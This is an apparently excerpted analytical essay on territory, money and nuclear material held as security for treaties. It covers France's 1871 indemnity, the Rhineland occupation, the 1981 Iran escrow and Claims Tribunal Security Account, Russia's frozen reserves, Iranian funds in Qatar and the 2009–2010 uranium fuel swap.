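France ended its war with Prussia and the other German states by a preliminary peace on 26 February 1871. It gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine and promised to pay 5 billion francs. Devereux and Smith (2005), in *Transfer Problem Dynamics*, put the indemnity at 22 per cent of a year's French output. The pledge for payment was other French territory that German troops held, not the lost provinces, which Germany meant to keep. The *Préliminaires de paix entre l'Empire allemand et la France* name six eastern departments and the fortress of Belfort as the *gage*, or pledge, for the last 3 billion. Germany could keep up to 50,000 men there, and France had to feed them.

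The *Treaty of Frankfurt*, signed on 10 May, set the dates. The revolutionary Commune then controlled Paris, and France owed the first half-billion within thirty days of its government recovering the city. Another billion was due during 1871, half a billion on 1 May 1872, and the last 3 billion on 2 March 1874, with interest at 5 per cent. Three later conventions changed some of the steps, and the evacuation finally went like this:

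| What France had paid, in francs | What Germany then evacuated |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Somme, Seine-Inférieure and Eure |
| 1.5 billion at the latest | Oise, Seine-et-Oise, Seine-et-Marne, Seine and the forts of Paris |
| 1.5 billion, plus a signed promise of the next 0.5 billion | Aisne, Aube, Côte-d'Or, Haute-Saône, Doubs and Jura |
| 2.5 billion | Marne and Haute-Marne |
| About 4.5 billion | Ardennes, Meuse, Vosges, Meurthe-et-Moselle and Belfort, but not Verdun |
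| 5 billion | Verdun |

Germany kept some control over the land it evacuated. The Spectator reported that the convention of October 1871 required France to treat the six departments in the third row as neutral ground until May and send no troops there. Under the convention of June 1872, Germany could reoccupy evacuated departments if France defaulted, and French forces again had to stay out of them, so German soldiers could have returned without a battle.

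Germany held the land and also judged whether France had met the terms for its return. This would normally be dangerous for the country giving the security, but withdrawal depended mainly on payment, and neither side could easily lie about whether half a billion francs had arrived. The one exception was the area around Paris, where Germany could stay until it considered order sufficiently restored. The Journal du Lot accused Germany of using the Paris rising to obtain this condition. Even there, the treaty required Germany to leave once France had paid the third half-billion, whatever Germany thought about order.

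Paying in instalments protected France too. If Germany had taken the money for the Marne and kept the Marne, France could have stopped paying. That protection shrank with every payment, and by 1873 the French were worried that Germany would keep Belfort. George Bancroft, the American envoy in Berlin, thought the fortress would be worth more than a billion francs to Germany, and after the payment due in early May France would owe only one billion more. The convention of March 1873 dealt with this by returning Belfort in July and leaving Germany with Verdun until September. Bancroft reported in *Mr. Bancroft to Mr. Fish* that the French were particularly pleased to be free of this anxiety. Williamson's king likewise wanted to leave the holder with the hostage it had less reason to keep.

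### Why France paid early

France raised most of the money with two public loans, of about 2 billion francs in 1871 and 3 billion in 1872, plus several hundred million to cover costs and interest. Constanty's *Le prix à payer pour libérer le territoire* reports that investors paid 82.5 francs in the first loan, and 84.5 in the second, for a bond that yielded 5 francs a year, so the government borrowed at about 6 per cent. Investors offered more than twice the amount wanted in 1871 and more than thirteen times in 1872. Some acted out of patriotism, but bankers hoping for a quick profit inflated the 1872 figure.

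France also had to pay in a form Germany would accept, such as gold, silver or bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay that banks and merchants used to settle debts abroad. The French government bought about 120,000 of these bills, worth 4,248 million francs, according to the economist Frank Taussig's *International trade*. French investors helped by selling their foreign securities and buying their own government's bonds with the proceeds.

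France made its last payment on 5 September 1873, six months before the original deadline and eighteen months before the later one that the convention of 1872 had allowed. Paying early raised its interest bill. The debt to Germany cost 5 per cent and the loan that replaced it almost 6, so on 3 billion francs France was paying roughly 28 million a year more. It saved the cost of feeding the German troops, which may have made up much of the difference, but its main gain was the return of its occupied territory. Devereux and Smith note that Adolphe Thiers, who led the French government until May 1873, was committed to paying early, and that Bismarck found him acceptable partly for that reason.

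*Franco-Prussian War Indemnities* (2023), a chapter in a history of reparations, argues that Germany probably could have collected the indemnity without its army. France could borrow easily and owned many foreign assets, so defaulting would have cost it more than paying. This is a good reason to think that France would have paid eventually, but it does not explain why France paid early, because a government that cares only about its credit can wait until the money is due.

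The loans also moved the risk of a French default from Germany to the bondholders. *The French Public Debt in the Nineteenth Century* (2024) reports that France's public debt rose from 12.7 billion francs in 1870 to 22.8 billion in 1876. When the last German soldiers left Verdun, Germany had no remaining claim on France that needed security.

### The Allies in the Rhineland, 1920 to 1930

The Treaty of Versailles used occupied land to secure far more promises. Article 428 made the German land west of the Rhine, together with bridgeheads across the river, a guarantee that Germany would carry out the whole treaty. That included paying reparations, permanently limiting its army to 100,000 men, and permanently keeping troops and fortifications out of the Rhineland itself.

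The French commander, Marshal Foch, wanted to hold the Rhine indefinitely. The prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, settled for a fifteen-year occupation in return for promises from Britain and the United States to help France if Germany attacked. The US Senate never approved the American treaty, and the British promise lapsed with it, leaving France without the guarantee that was supposed to outlast the occupation.

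The Office of the Historian's *Section I.—Western Europe (Art. 428 to 432)* sets out the clauses and what became of them. If Germany faithfully carried out the treaty, the Allies would leave a northern zone around Cologne after five years, a middle zone around Coblenz after ten, and the rest, including the bridgeheads of Mainz and Kehl, after fifteen. They could stay longer if they thought the guarantees against German aggression insufficient, and would leave at once if Germany fulfilled all its undertakings early. If the Reparation Commission found that Germany was refusing to meet its reparation obligations, the Allies would reoccupy some or all of the land, even after the fifteen years.

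The Treaty of Versailles came into force on 10 January 1920, and the Allies were due to leave the Cologne zone five years later. They refused because Germany had not disarmed as it had promised. They withdrew a year late, at the end of January 1926, after Germany had addressed some of their complaints and signed the Locarno treaties, in which it accepted its western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland. The delay is the best evidence that the occupation worked, to some degree, as security. But the diplomats judging Germany's compliance were also seeking its friendship, so it is hard to tell whether they withdrew because Germany had done enough or because they wanted better relations.

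Friendship explains the rest of the timetable. In August 1929 Belgium, Britain and France agreed to withdraw early as part of a settlement that included the Young Plan, a new schedule for reparations. They left the Coblenz zone by mid-December, a few weeks early, and the last French troops left on 30 June 1930, four and a half years early.

| Question | France, 1871–1873 | Rhineland, 1920–1930 |
|---|---|---|
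| What did the giver put at risk? | French departments and Belfort | German land west of the Rhine, with four bridgeheads |
| Who held it? | The German army | American, Belgian, British and French troops |
| Who decided that the giver had broken its promise? | Germany, mostly by counting money | The Allied governments, with the Reparation Commission ruling on reparations |
| What happened then? | Germany could stay or return | The Allies could stay, or return over reparations |
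| When did the giver get it back? | As it paid | After 5, 10 and 15 years, or earlier if the Allies were satisfied |

On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised zone. The treaty's right to reoccupy was useless by then because it covered only reparations, which Germany had stopped paying several years before. France could still have responded with force, but its generals wanted to mobilise first, its government would not act without Britain, and Britain did not think the matter worth a war. The League of Nations condemned the breach, but Germany kept its troops in the zone.

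Had the Allies stayed the full fifteen years instead of leaving early, Hitler would have had to wait a little longer at most, unless they had used their right to extend the occupation. The term would have ended in January 1935, two months before he announced conscription and fourteen months before he sent troops into the Rhineland. His first two years in power would have given the Allies good grounds for an extension, but governments that had been so keen to leave in 1929 might not have had the nerve to stay.

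### What instalments can secure

Releasing a pledge in parts works if the temptation to break the promise shrinks at least as fast as the pledge. A debt meets this condition. The less France owed, the less it could gain by refusing to pay, so Germany could safely hold less land.

Suppose a state pledges land worth 6 to it and recovers a third after each stage. If it forfeits the remaining land when it breaks its promise, and only then, that land must be worth at least as much to it as it would gain by breaking the promise. If the state owes 5, payable in three equal parts, the remaining land is worth more than the remaining debt until the debt is paid. If it has instead promised to stay disarmed, and would gain 5 by rearming at any time, the pledge is too small after the first stage, when the remaining land is worth only 4.

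| | Pledge left | Gain from not paying | Gain from rearming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first release | 4 | 3.3 | 5 |
| After the second release | 2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| After the third release | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The land is enough to secure the debt at every stage, but after the first release it is no longer enough to secure the promise to disarm. Each payment reduces what the giver could gain by defaulting on the debt, whereas ten years of compliance do not reduce what it could gain by rearming. Once the giver has all its land back, it can still gain 5 by rearming.

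The reparations were harder to secure than the French indemnity. France knew from the beginning what it owed, but Germany signed in June 1919, and the Reparation Commission announced the total of 132 billion gold marks only in April 1921. Thiers could also tell French taxpayers which departments their money would free. No German chancellor could promise anything so definite, because the treaty tied withdrawal to set dates and general good behaviour rather than to particular payments.

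A temporary occupation can make sense because the temptation to break the treaty may fade by itself as a new government settles in and trade revives. The victors would then need the land only for the dangerous years. An essay at the History News Network credits the occupation of 1815 to 1818 with helping to reconcile France to its former enemies. The statesmen who signed at Locarno hoped for the same change, and in 1929 their hope looked well founded. But an occupation with a fixed end cannot itself cause such a change, though it allows time for it.

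After the occupying troops left the Rhineland, the demilitarized zone still served as a pledge of Germany's good behavior. As long as the zone held no German army, France could enter it easily and threaten the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. This gave Germany a reason to behave, much as the exposure of their cities later did for the superpowers. But Germany controlled the zone and could take back the pledge in a morning by sending in troops, as Hitler did.

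To secure a lasting promise, the holder needs a pledge it can keep for as long as the promise runs. If the pledge is land, that would mean occupying it indefinitely, which differs from annexation mainly in name. A deposit kept abroad indefinitely might be easier to accept, and some people have proposed housing AI chips in another country for this reason.

### What the holder pays

Even a short occupation is expensive. France fed the German troops, but Germany still had to keep 50,000 men away from home for most of two years. In 1919 the German delegation pointed out that the upkeep of the Allied armies would come out of the same German revenues as the reparations, so the more the Allies spent on the occupation, the less they would collect. The argument was self-interested but correct. Germany paid only half of the 60 million marks set aside for the last months of the Allied occupation, while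 France paid 35 per cent, Britain 12 and Belgium 3.

An occupation also angers the people whose promise it is meant to secure. The Spectator reported that the convention of June 1872, which was supposed to ease France's position, revived all the bitterness of defeat when it was published. The occupation secured the money, but France was still not reconciled to the peace when the Germans left Nancy the next year. The inhabitants hung out flags and put tricolour ribbons on their poodles. The Evening Star's *The Evacuation of Nancy* also describes black crape tied to the colours of Metz and Strasbourg, which were not being returned to France.

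When several states hold land as a pledge, it can also divide them. In January 1923 the Reparation Commission found Germany in default on coal deliveries, with the British member voting against, and France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in response. Britain refused to take part, and the United States withdrew its last troops from the Rhine that month. German workers in the Ruhr stopped work with their government's support. France got deliveries moving again, but in 1924 it accepted the Dawes Plan, which eased Germany's payments, and agreed to leave the Ruhr. After that, Germany had good reason to doubt that the Allies would enforce the treaty together again.

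### Coercion already under way

The German delegation in 1919 made the more basic complaint that the occupation carried the principle of force over into the peace. The Allies answered by quoting President Wilson's remark that "there will be parties to the peace whose promises have proved untrustworthy". This explains why they wanted security, but Germany still had not freely offered the Rhineland.

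In the theory, a giver puts up a pledge because the agreement leaves it better off than no agreement would. This was technically true of France in 1871 and Germany in 1919, since the alternative was for the enemy to resume the war and take more. But the holder had created that alternative, so the loser's consent revealed little about its intentions, as with the cities that surrendered to Rome. The army guarding the land can also use force if the loser breaks its word. On the day of signing, such a pledge differs little from direct coercion.

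The difference appears later, if the occupier has bound itself to withdraw. In the preliminary peace of 1871, the German emperor said he was willing to accept a financial guarantee in place of the occupied land if France could offer a good enough one. Germany then returned each department on terms that both sides could check, and the occupation ended once France had paid the debt. France had been coerced into the agreement, but it could end the occupation by paying a known sum. Germany could not do the same under the Treaty of Versailles, because some of its promises had no final payment.

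This limits what governments that negotiate as equals can learn from either case. They can copy the French timetable, in which each step in carrying out the treaty releases part of the pledge. They are unlikely to pledge land, because no state that has a choice lets a foreign army hold its provinces. Such a state would have to pledge something it can place abroad, such as gold or money in a foreign bank.

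## State money held abroad: Iran's escrow of 1981 and Russia's frozen reserves

Governments keep much of their wealth in other countries. A central bank needs reserves of foreign currency, bonds and gold to pay for imports and support its own currency, and it usually keeps many of them in places like New York, London or Brussels, where they are easiest to use. A government that wants to pledge money may therefore barely need to move it. But the state holding the money can also seize it without any agreement. The United States did this to Iran in 1979, and fourteen months later the two governments used the seized money to set up an escrow that secured the release of 52 American captives. Western governments did the same to Russia in 2022, and in November 2026 they were still arguing about what to do with the money.

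### The captives and the money

On 4 November 1979, Iranian militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff captive. Ten days later President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets under American control, which included gold at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and deposits with American banks at home and abroad. Each side now held something the other wanted, but neither would hand it over first. Once the captives were free, the United States could keep the money for the American companies that were suing Iran. If the United States returned the money first, Iran could keep the captives and demand more.

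Algeria, which both governments accepted as an intermediary, helped them to design an exchange. The terms are in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the documents that go with it, usually called the Algiers Accords. They set out this order of events:

1. The New York Fed would sell Iran's American government bonds at the market price. It would send the proceeds to the Bank of England, with the gold and the deposits from the foreign branches of American banks.
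2. The Bank of England would hold everything in accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent.
3. Once the accounts contained $7.955 billion, including 1.6 million ounces of gold valued at $940 million, Algeria's central bank would notify both governments, and Iran would let the captives go immediately.
4. When Algeria's government had certified in writing that all 52 had safely left Iran, its central bank would tell the Bank of England how to divide the money.

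Until Algeria issued the certificate, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and Algeria issued the certificate within the 72 hours, the Bank of England still had to divide the money as planned, so the United States could not reclaim it by giving notice as the captives' plane took off. If the 72 hours ran out without a certificate, or if Iran gave the notice, the money went back to the United States.

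The hostages flew out of Tehran on 20 January 1981, minutes after Ronald Reagan succeeded Jimmy Carter as president. The Bank of England, on Algeria's instructions, sent the largest share of the escrowed money straight back to New York (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986).

| Amount | Destination |
|---|---|
| $3.667 billion | The New York Fed, to repay loans to Iran from groups of banks that included an American one |
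| $1.418 billion | Kept in escrow to settle Iran's other debts to American banks, with any surplus going to Iran |
| About $2.87 billion | Iran's central bank |

Iran therefore recovered little more than a third of the money at once. It also benefited in part from the rest, because the payments to the banks cancelled debts that Iran had said it would pay.

### Why both sides accepted the escrow

Iran feared that the United States or an American court would keep the money, and the United States feared paying for captives it never got back. By the time the captives boarded their plane, the money was outside the United States, held in Algeria's name at the Bank of England, which would send Iran nothing until they had left. Only the money had to go into escrow, because Iran needed it to be safe before releasing the captives, while the United States needed only to know that they had gone. Iran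 therefore kept the captives until the end.

The Accords also separated the judge from the custodian. Algeria decided whether Iran had performed, and the Bank of England, which had no say in that decision, held the gold. Neither could have stolen the money without the other's help. Algeria's task was also easy, because it only had to check that the 52 people on a list from the United States were out of Iran. The money was in escrow for only hours, which left little time for anyone to find a reason to change the terms, and any change required the written consent of all four signatories to the escrow agreement.

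Both governments made their pledges under pressure. Iran had gained its bargaining power through the kind of hostage-taking that the United Nations convention of December 1979 required its parties to punish, and the United States had gained its own by freezing another state's property. The money belonged to Iran throughout, so the United States put only its control over the money at risk. Still, the Accords show that two hostile governments can turn a seized asset into a working pledge. To do so, they had to agree on who would hold the money, what would trigger its release and where it would go.

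### The Security Account

The exchange of captives for money was over in a day. Iran's promise to pay the American companies and individuals with claims against it would take decades to carry out and needed a different kind of security.

American courts had attached many of Iran's assets, ordering banks to hold them for claimants who might later win. The United States agreed to end the lawsuits and lift the attachments. The claims would go instead to a new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, with nine members. Each government appointed three, and those six chose the other three. Courts in any country could enforce the tribunal's awards, but American claimants would seldom need to go to court, because Iran agreed to keep money on deposit to pay them.

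The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how that deposit, the Security Account, worked. In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian money, held by American banks in the United States, to the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, which put $1 billion into the Security Account and sent the rest to Iran. Until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it, Iran had to restore the balance to $500 million whenever it fell below that level. Any money left in the account after that certification would go to Iran.

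Algeria's central bank again served as escrow agent. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), records that Algeria asked the Netherlands to give the bank legal protection in that role. Without such protection, a creditor who sued the bank might have been able to reach the money or at least delay payments.

At a hearing in 1999, the two sides disagreed about who had proposed the account. Behzad Nabavi, who had been Iran's chief negotiator, supported his government's claim that it had offered the account voluntarily, to show that the new regime honoured its obligations. William Lake, one of the American lawyers who had drafted the Accords, testified that the United States had asked for security. An Iranian message of December 1980 partly supports Nabavi, since it offered a cash guarantee of $1 billion that would "never drop below $500 million". But the United States had by then held Iran's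 money for a year, and Iran made the offer to recover the rest of it, so the offer is weaker evidence of good faith than Nabavi suggested.

The account suited both governments. American claimants gave up their attachments in exchange for a fund outside Iran's control. Iran got about half of the money from the American banks immediately and escaped the American courts. But the United States deposited nothing to secure awards in Iran's favour, a large imbalance that Iran later complained about.

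The account worked for the claimants. According to a State Department statement quoted in The Jewish Press, about 4,700 private American claims went through the tribunal in its first twenty years and produced more than $2.5 billion in payments. The duty to refill the account mattered a great deal, because these payments were two and a half times the original deposit.

### Iran stops refilling the account

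Iran refilled the account for many years, partly with interest that the tribunal had ruled in 1982 should accumulate separately for that purpose. On 5 November 1992, large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million. The Settlement Bank notified Iran the same day, but Iran did not refill the account. The United States brought the matter to the tribunal in September 1993.

Iran's best argument was that the account already contained enough. By 1999, it said, only two private American claims remained, totaling no more than $62 million before interest, so it saw no reason to lock up another quarter of a billion dollars. Iran also pointed out that in other cases states had let the security shrink as the debtor performed. Germany had done this in France after 1871. The United States replied that the Accords set a minimum of $500 million, and that Iran had known from the start that the number of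 claims would fall. It also had a counterclaim against Iran, which it said would bring the total above $500 million.

In December 2000 the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal agreed with the United States. It found that the two governments could have written a declining guarantee into the Accords but had not. It also rejected Iran's test for a practical reason: the tribunal would have had to decide every remaining case before it could know how much security was enough. With a fixed floor, anyone could check compliance by comparing the balance with $500 million.

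The tribunal declared that Iran had been in breach since 1992 and said that it expected Iran to comply, but it did not order Iran to pay. Nearly four years later the account was still short, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) "requested" Iran to fill it. The tribunal explained that it usually phrased its orders as requests and had no power to enforce them.

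A pledge secured Iran's promise to pay awards, but nothing secured its promise to keep refilling that pledge. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance that Iran would lose anything by breaking the second promise was close to zero. The United States proposed two ways to raise it. It first asked to pay any money it owed Iran into the Security Account until the account was full. The tribunal refused in 2000 because it would not assume that Iran would continue to breach its duty to refill the account. In the later case, the United States asked the tribunal to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran complied, and the tribunal replied that its job was to decide claims. Either measure would have made Iran wait for money it wanted. The two governments had already agreed to something similar in 1996, when the United States placed part of a settlement it owed Iran in the account.

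American claimants seem to have lost nothing by the breach. Iran had promised at the 1999 hearing to add money if the account ever proved too small, and by the next hearing, in 2003, it could say that it had paid all the private American awards. Iran broke its promise when nearly all the awards secured by the account had been paid, and it gained the use of some $250 million. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a state would do if refilling a deposit cost it billions.

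The American counterclaim that helped to keep the account open was part of Case B1, a dispute over Iranian money held by the United States. Before the revolution, Iran had paid for American weapons through a trust fund in the United States. The fund had no neutral custodian, and after the revolution the United States kept the balance for 37 years. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) connects the case with the settlement of January 2016, in which the United States agreed to return the $400 million in the fund and about $1.3 billion in interest. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, Washington delivered the $400 million in cash almost as Iran released five Americans, and Republicans called the payment a ransom. The same article reports that other Iranian claims were still undecided in February 2026.

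### Russia's reserves

Russia's central bank had put reserves into European and American bonds, as most central banks do, and left them with custodians abroad. It had never pledged them as security. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments barred those custodians from letting the central bank use or move the bonds. UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets* (2026) puts the frozen total at about $300 billion, roughly two-thirds of it in Europe.

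Most of the European share is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. At the end of September 2026 it had €204 billion in frozen Russian assets, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The Russian government's share is a little smaller, although the article describes all of it as the government's. Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg's, says that private Russian investors owned about €13 billion of the €193 billion then frozen at Euroclear.

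The difference between these reserves and a pledge becomes clear when they are set beside the Iranian money.

| Question | Escrow of January 1981 | Security Account | Russian reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the giver put at risk? | $7.955 billion of Iranian money under American control | $1 billion, then at least $500 million | About $300 billion, without agreeing to |
| Who held it? | The Bank of England, for Algeria | A Dutch bank, for Algeria | Euroclear and other institutions in the states that froze it |
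| Who decided that the giver had broken its promise? | Algeria | The tribunal | The governments that froze it |
| What happened then? | The money went back to the United States | The account paid the claimants | Russia lost the use of the money, and the EU took most of the income at Euroclear |
| When did the giver get it back? | Once the captives had left | After Iran had paid all awards | No agreed date |

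Nobody had told Russia beforehand what it must do to keep its reserves safe. Western leaders threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few weeks afterwards that no one had predicted the central bank's money would be frozen. He had his own reasons to call the freeze an outrage, but if the Russian government really had not expected it, fear of it cannot have influenced the decision to invade. A pledge must be visible before the breach to deter it, whereas the freeze was direct coercion.

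Income from the frozen money now helps to fund Ukraine. As Russia's bonds mature, cash builds up at Euroclear, which is not allowed to pay it out and so invests it. Life.ru's *Euroclear получил €3,6 млрд доходов от замороженных активов России* (2026), citing the company's accounts, gives the interest as €6.9 billion in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The decline reflects lower interest rates. Most of this income goes to the European Union as a "windfall contribution", and by August 2026 the EU had received about €8 billion in five payments. The EU spends part of it on military aid and part on servicing loans to Ukraine, including the loans of about $50 billion that the G7 countries agreed in 2024.

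The EU argues that Russia is entitled to its bonds and the cash they turn into, but not to the interest that Euroclear earns because it cannot hand the cash over. Whatever the argument's legal merits, governments used it to raise a large sum without touching the principal.

### The fight over the principal

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by having Euroclear lend the cash itself to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations, and until then Russia would keep a claim on Euroclear for the full amount. The EU would not formally confiscate the money, but Russia could recover it only by paying for the damage it had done.

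Belgium objected most strongly to the plan. If a court ruled for Russia, or a peace treaty ended the freeze, Euroclear would owe Russia money that Ukraine had already spent, and Belgium might have to cover the debt. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) names the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, as the plan's leading opponent when EU leaders failed to agree on it that December. The leaders instead borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit, but they did agree to freeze the assets indefinitely. Until then, every member state had to approve an extension every six months, so a single government could have released the money by refusing.

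The dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026. On 18 November the Commission proposed lending Ukraine up to €45 billion more in 2027, and supporters of using the Russian assets asked why European taxpayers should pay. The campaigner Hugo Dixon wants the EU to move the assets from Euroclear to another European custodian and promise to compensate anyone who loses by the transfer. When The Kyiv Independent asked how the EU would compensate Euroclear or Belgium, he said the EU would have to decide. In October, officials had told the same newspaper that using the assets was at the bottom of their list of options.

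Russia has meanwhile targeted property within its reach. Its central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025 for 18.17 trillion roubles, or about $250 billion. According to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστήριο της Μόσχας δικαίωσε την Κεντρική Τράπεζα της Ρωσίας για την δέσμευση* (2026), the bank won in May, and Euroclear's lawyers complained that the court had denied the company a fair trial. A higher court rejected the appeal in July. President Putin then placed several European businesses in Russia under "temporary administration", including six Nestlé factories and more than 200 Auchan supermarkets. UNN reports that the local subsidiaries of UniCredit and Raiffeisen banks may follow. The central bank has also challenged the indefinite freeze before the EU's court in Luxembourg.

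European companies in Russia thus became hostages too, in the economists' sense. Neither they nor the Russian central bank had agreed to this. Unlike the mutual pledges Raub recommends, these hostages secure no agreement, so each side keeps taking whatever assets it can.

A peace treaty could include an agreement on Russia's frozen reserves, so negotiators have argued about the money. The G7 governments have said they will keep it frozen until Russia pays for the damage it has caused. A 28-point American plan drafted in November 2025 would have put $100 billion of the reserves into an American-led reconstruction of Ukraine, with the United States taking half the profits. Much of the rest would have gone into a joint American and Russian investment fund.

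These proposals treat the reserves mainly as compensation, or as a prize. If the money were also to secure Russia's promise not to attack again, the treaty would have to keep much of it in custody and set conditions for its return to Russia. Rebuilding Ukraine will cost almost three times what Euroclear holds, so the case for spending the money is strong, but once Ukraine has spent it, it can no longer restrain Russia. Charles V could ransom the French princes to their father in 1530 because he still held them. And if the treaty returned the money after a few years of peace, the pledge might end while the temptation to break the promise remained, as happened in the Rhineland.

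### Will other states keep their money at home?

Opponents of using the principal warn that it would frighten other governments and investors away from Europe. At a European Parliament hearing on 19 November 2026, Edwin De Pauw of Euroclear said that people in the markets had questioned Europe's commitment to the rule of law and the protection of property. He said that scaring them could "raise the cost of attracting capital to Europe".

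De Pauw may be right, but Euroclear is not neutral, because it bears the lawsuits and the retaliation. These cost it €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, most of it set aside for claims in Russian courts. The company's results also cast some doubt on the warning. In the same period it reported record income from its ordinary business, although the EU had already frozen the Russian assets indefinitely and taken billions of euros of the interest.

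Central banks added more than 1,000 tonnes of gold, which they can store at home, in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade. Fear of a freeze is a plausible reason, especially for China. It hardly explains the purchases by Poland, which was among the largest buyers and has no reason to expect sanctions from its allies. A rising gold price and worry about inflation or war probably mattered as well. If the freeze had badly frightened central banks, they should also have sold euros, but the euro's share of the world's reserves stayed at about a fifth over the same years.

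This evidence does not test the claim directly, because the EU has not taken the principal. A central bank may tolerate a freeze, which could end one day, but still withdraw its reserves after a confiscation. The difference is probably smaller than Euroclear suggests, though, because a government that needs its reserves in a war cannot use them in either case, as governments learned in 2022.

Governments also can't easily move their reserves out of reach. Russia sold most of its dollars in the years before the invasion because it feared American sanctions. It bought gold and Chinese yuan, but also euros, and still lost the use of about half its reserves. Even neutral Switzerland joined the freeze. Few markets outside the West are large and open enough to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars.

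Deposits that secure a treaty are different because a state can refuse to make them. The freeze makes a deposit a stronger deterrent because forfeiture is more believable now that nobody can assume Western governments would leave a great power's money alone. But a state will also wonder whether the holder might take the deposit over a dispute unrelated to the treaty, even if the state has not breached it. As in the example of the mountain pass, a modest rise in that risk can make a deposit not worth offering.

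Using Russia's principal would strengthen both effects, and the second would do more harm to future treaties. Europe could limit the damage by taking the money only under a rule that it announced in advance and applied to itself, for instance that an aggressor's reserves can be used to pay for the damage it does. Other governments would then know what to avoid. An arrangement improvised for one country at an EU summit would give them less guidance. The danger of a general flight from the euro seems overstated, given how little the markets have reacted so far. The danger that a rival state will refuse to leave a deposit in Western hands is more serious, and Iran has recent experience of it.

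### Iran's money in Qatar

In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement over Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions, which trapped about $6 billion from Iranian oil sales in South Korean banks. Reuters' *US agrees to unfreeze Iranian assets held in Qatar, other countries* (2026) reports that in September 2023, under a deal mediated by Qatar, the money moved to Qatari bank accounts, Iran freed five Americans, and the United States freed five Iranians. Iran could spend the money only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods from approved suppliers, under US Treasury supervision. On 7 October the Palestinian group Hamas, an Iranian ally, attacked Israel, and the Biden administration then blocked the money again.

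Iran had already sent the prisoners home when Washington withheld the payment over a different dispute. Whatever part Iran had in arming Hamas, it had made no promise about Hamas in the prisoner exchange. This is an almost pure case of opportunism by the holder, though many Americans saw it as common sense. In 1981 most of the money had moved within hours of the captives' departure, once a third country confirmed that they had left. In 2023 Qatar held the money, but the United States could stop every payment.

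The same $6 billion came up in negotiations again after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In April a senior Iranian source told Reuters that Washington had agreed to release frozen funds, and that the release was directly linked to safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Sputnik's *Iranian President Confirms Unfreezing of $6Bln in Iran's Funds* (2026), a report from Russian state media, outlines the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on 18 June. The memorandum provided for an end to the fighting, set timetables for lifting the American blockade of Iran's ports and reopening the strait, and left the nuclear dispute to talks within 60 days.

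Iranian officials then spoke of $12 billion. Stratfor's *U.S., Iran* (2026) cites an Iranian news agency's report that the money would go through intermediary accounts in two instalments of $6 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and Qatar were working on a mechanism that would again let Iran buy humanitarian goods, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Qatar to unfreeze 6 bln dollars in Iranian frozen assets*. On 29 June President Pezeshkian of Iran announced that Qatar would release the first $6 billion. American officials said they had released nothing so far, according to Business Standard's *Qatar to release $6 bn in frozen assets amid US talks* (2026). That weekend American aircraft had bombed Iran, and Iran had fired drones and missiles at Bahrain and Kuwait.

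Paying in two instalments limits how much either side can lose at once, as it did for France and Germany in 1871. If the mechanism resembles the one used in 2023, Washington will still be able to stop the payments over any dispute. But Iran could respond by closing the strait again, whereas in October 2023 it had no prisoners left to withhold.

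## Uranium and warheads placed in outside custody

The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 postponed settling their nuclear dispute, much of which concerns Iran's enriched uranium and whether it should leave the country. Money is easier to place in outside custody, because returning it seldom puts anyone in immediate danger. Returning uranium or warheads might start a war, so governments have mostly either given them up permanently or kept them at home. Iran sent nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015. In the 1990s a former head of the CIA proposed that the United States and Russia each lock up their warheads on their own soil, where observers from the other country would count them.

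### The fuel swap of 2009 and 2010

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Most power stations need fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The early stages of enrichment take the most work, so a country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done well over half the enrichment work for a bomb.

In 2009 Iran needed fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes. France, Russia and the United States offered to produce it from Iran's own uranium. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms, roughly three-quarters of its stock, to Russia in one shipment and get finished fuel from France about a year later. Iran's negotiators accepted the idea in October, but politicians in Tehran asked what would happen if the fuel never came. France had already refused to deliver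 uranium from an enrichment plant in which Iran had owned a share since the 1970s. Iran proposed to hand over its uranium only on its own soil and only when the fuel arrived. The other states were worried about the stock staying in Iran during that year, and this proposal would have kept it there.

The United States then suggested that Turkey hold the uranium "in escrow" and return it if the fuel did not arrive, as President Obama described the proposal in an April 2010 letter to Brazil's president. Iran ignored the suggestion for months, but on 17 May it accepted a similar arrangement in a declaration with Brazil and Turkey. The uranium would remain Iranian property, and Turkey would return it on request if the other side did not keep to the terms.

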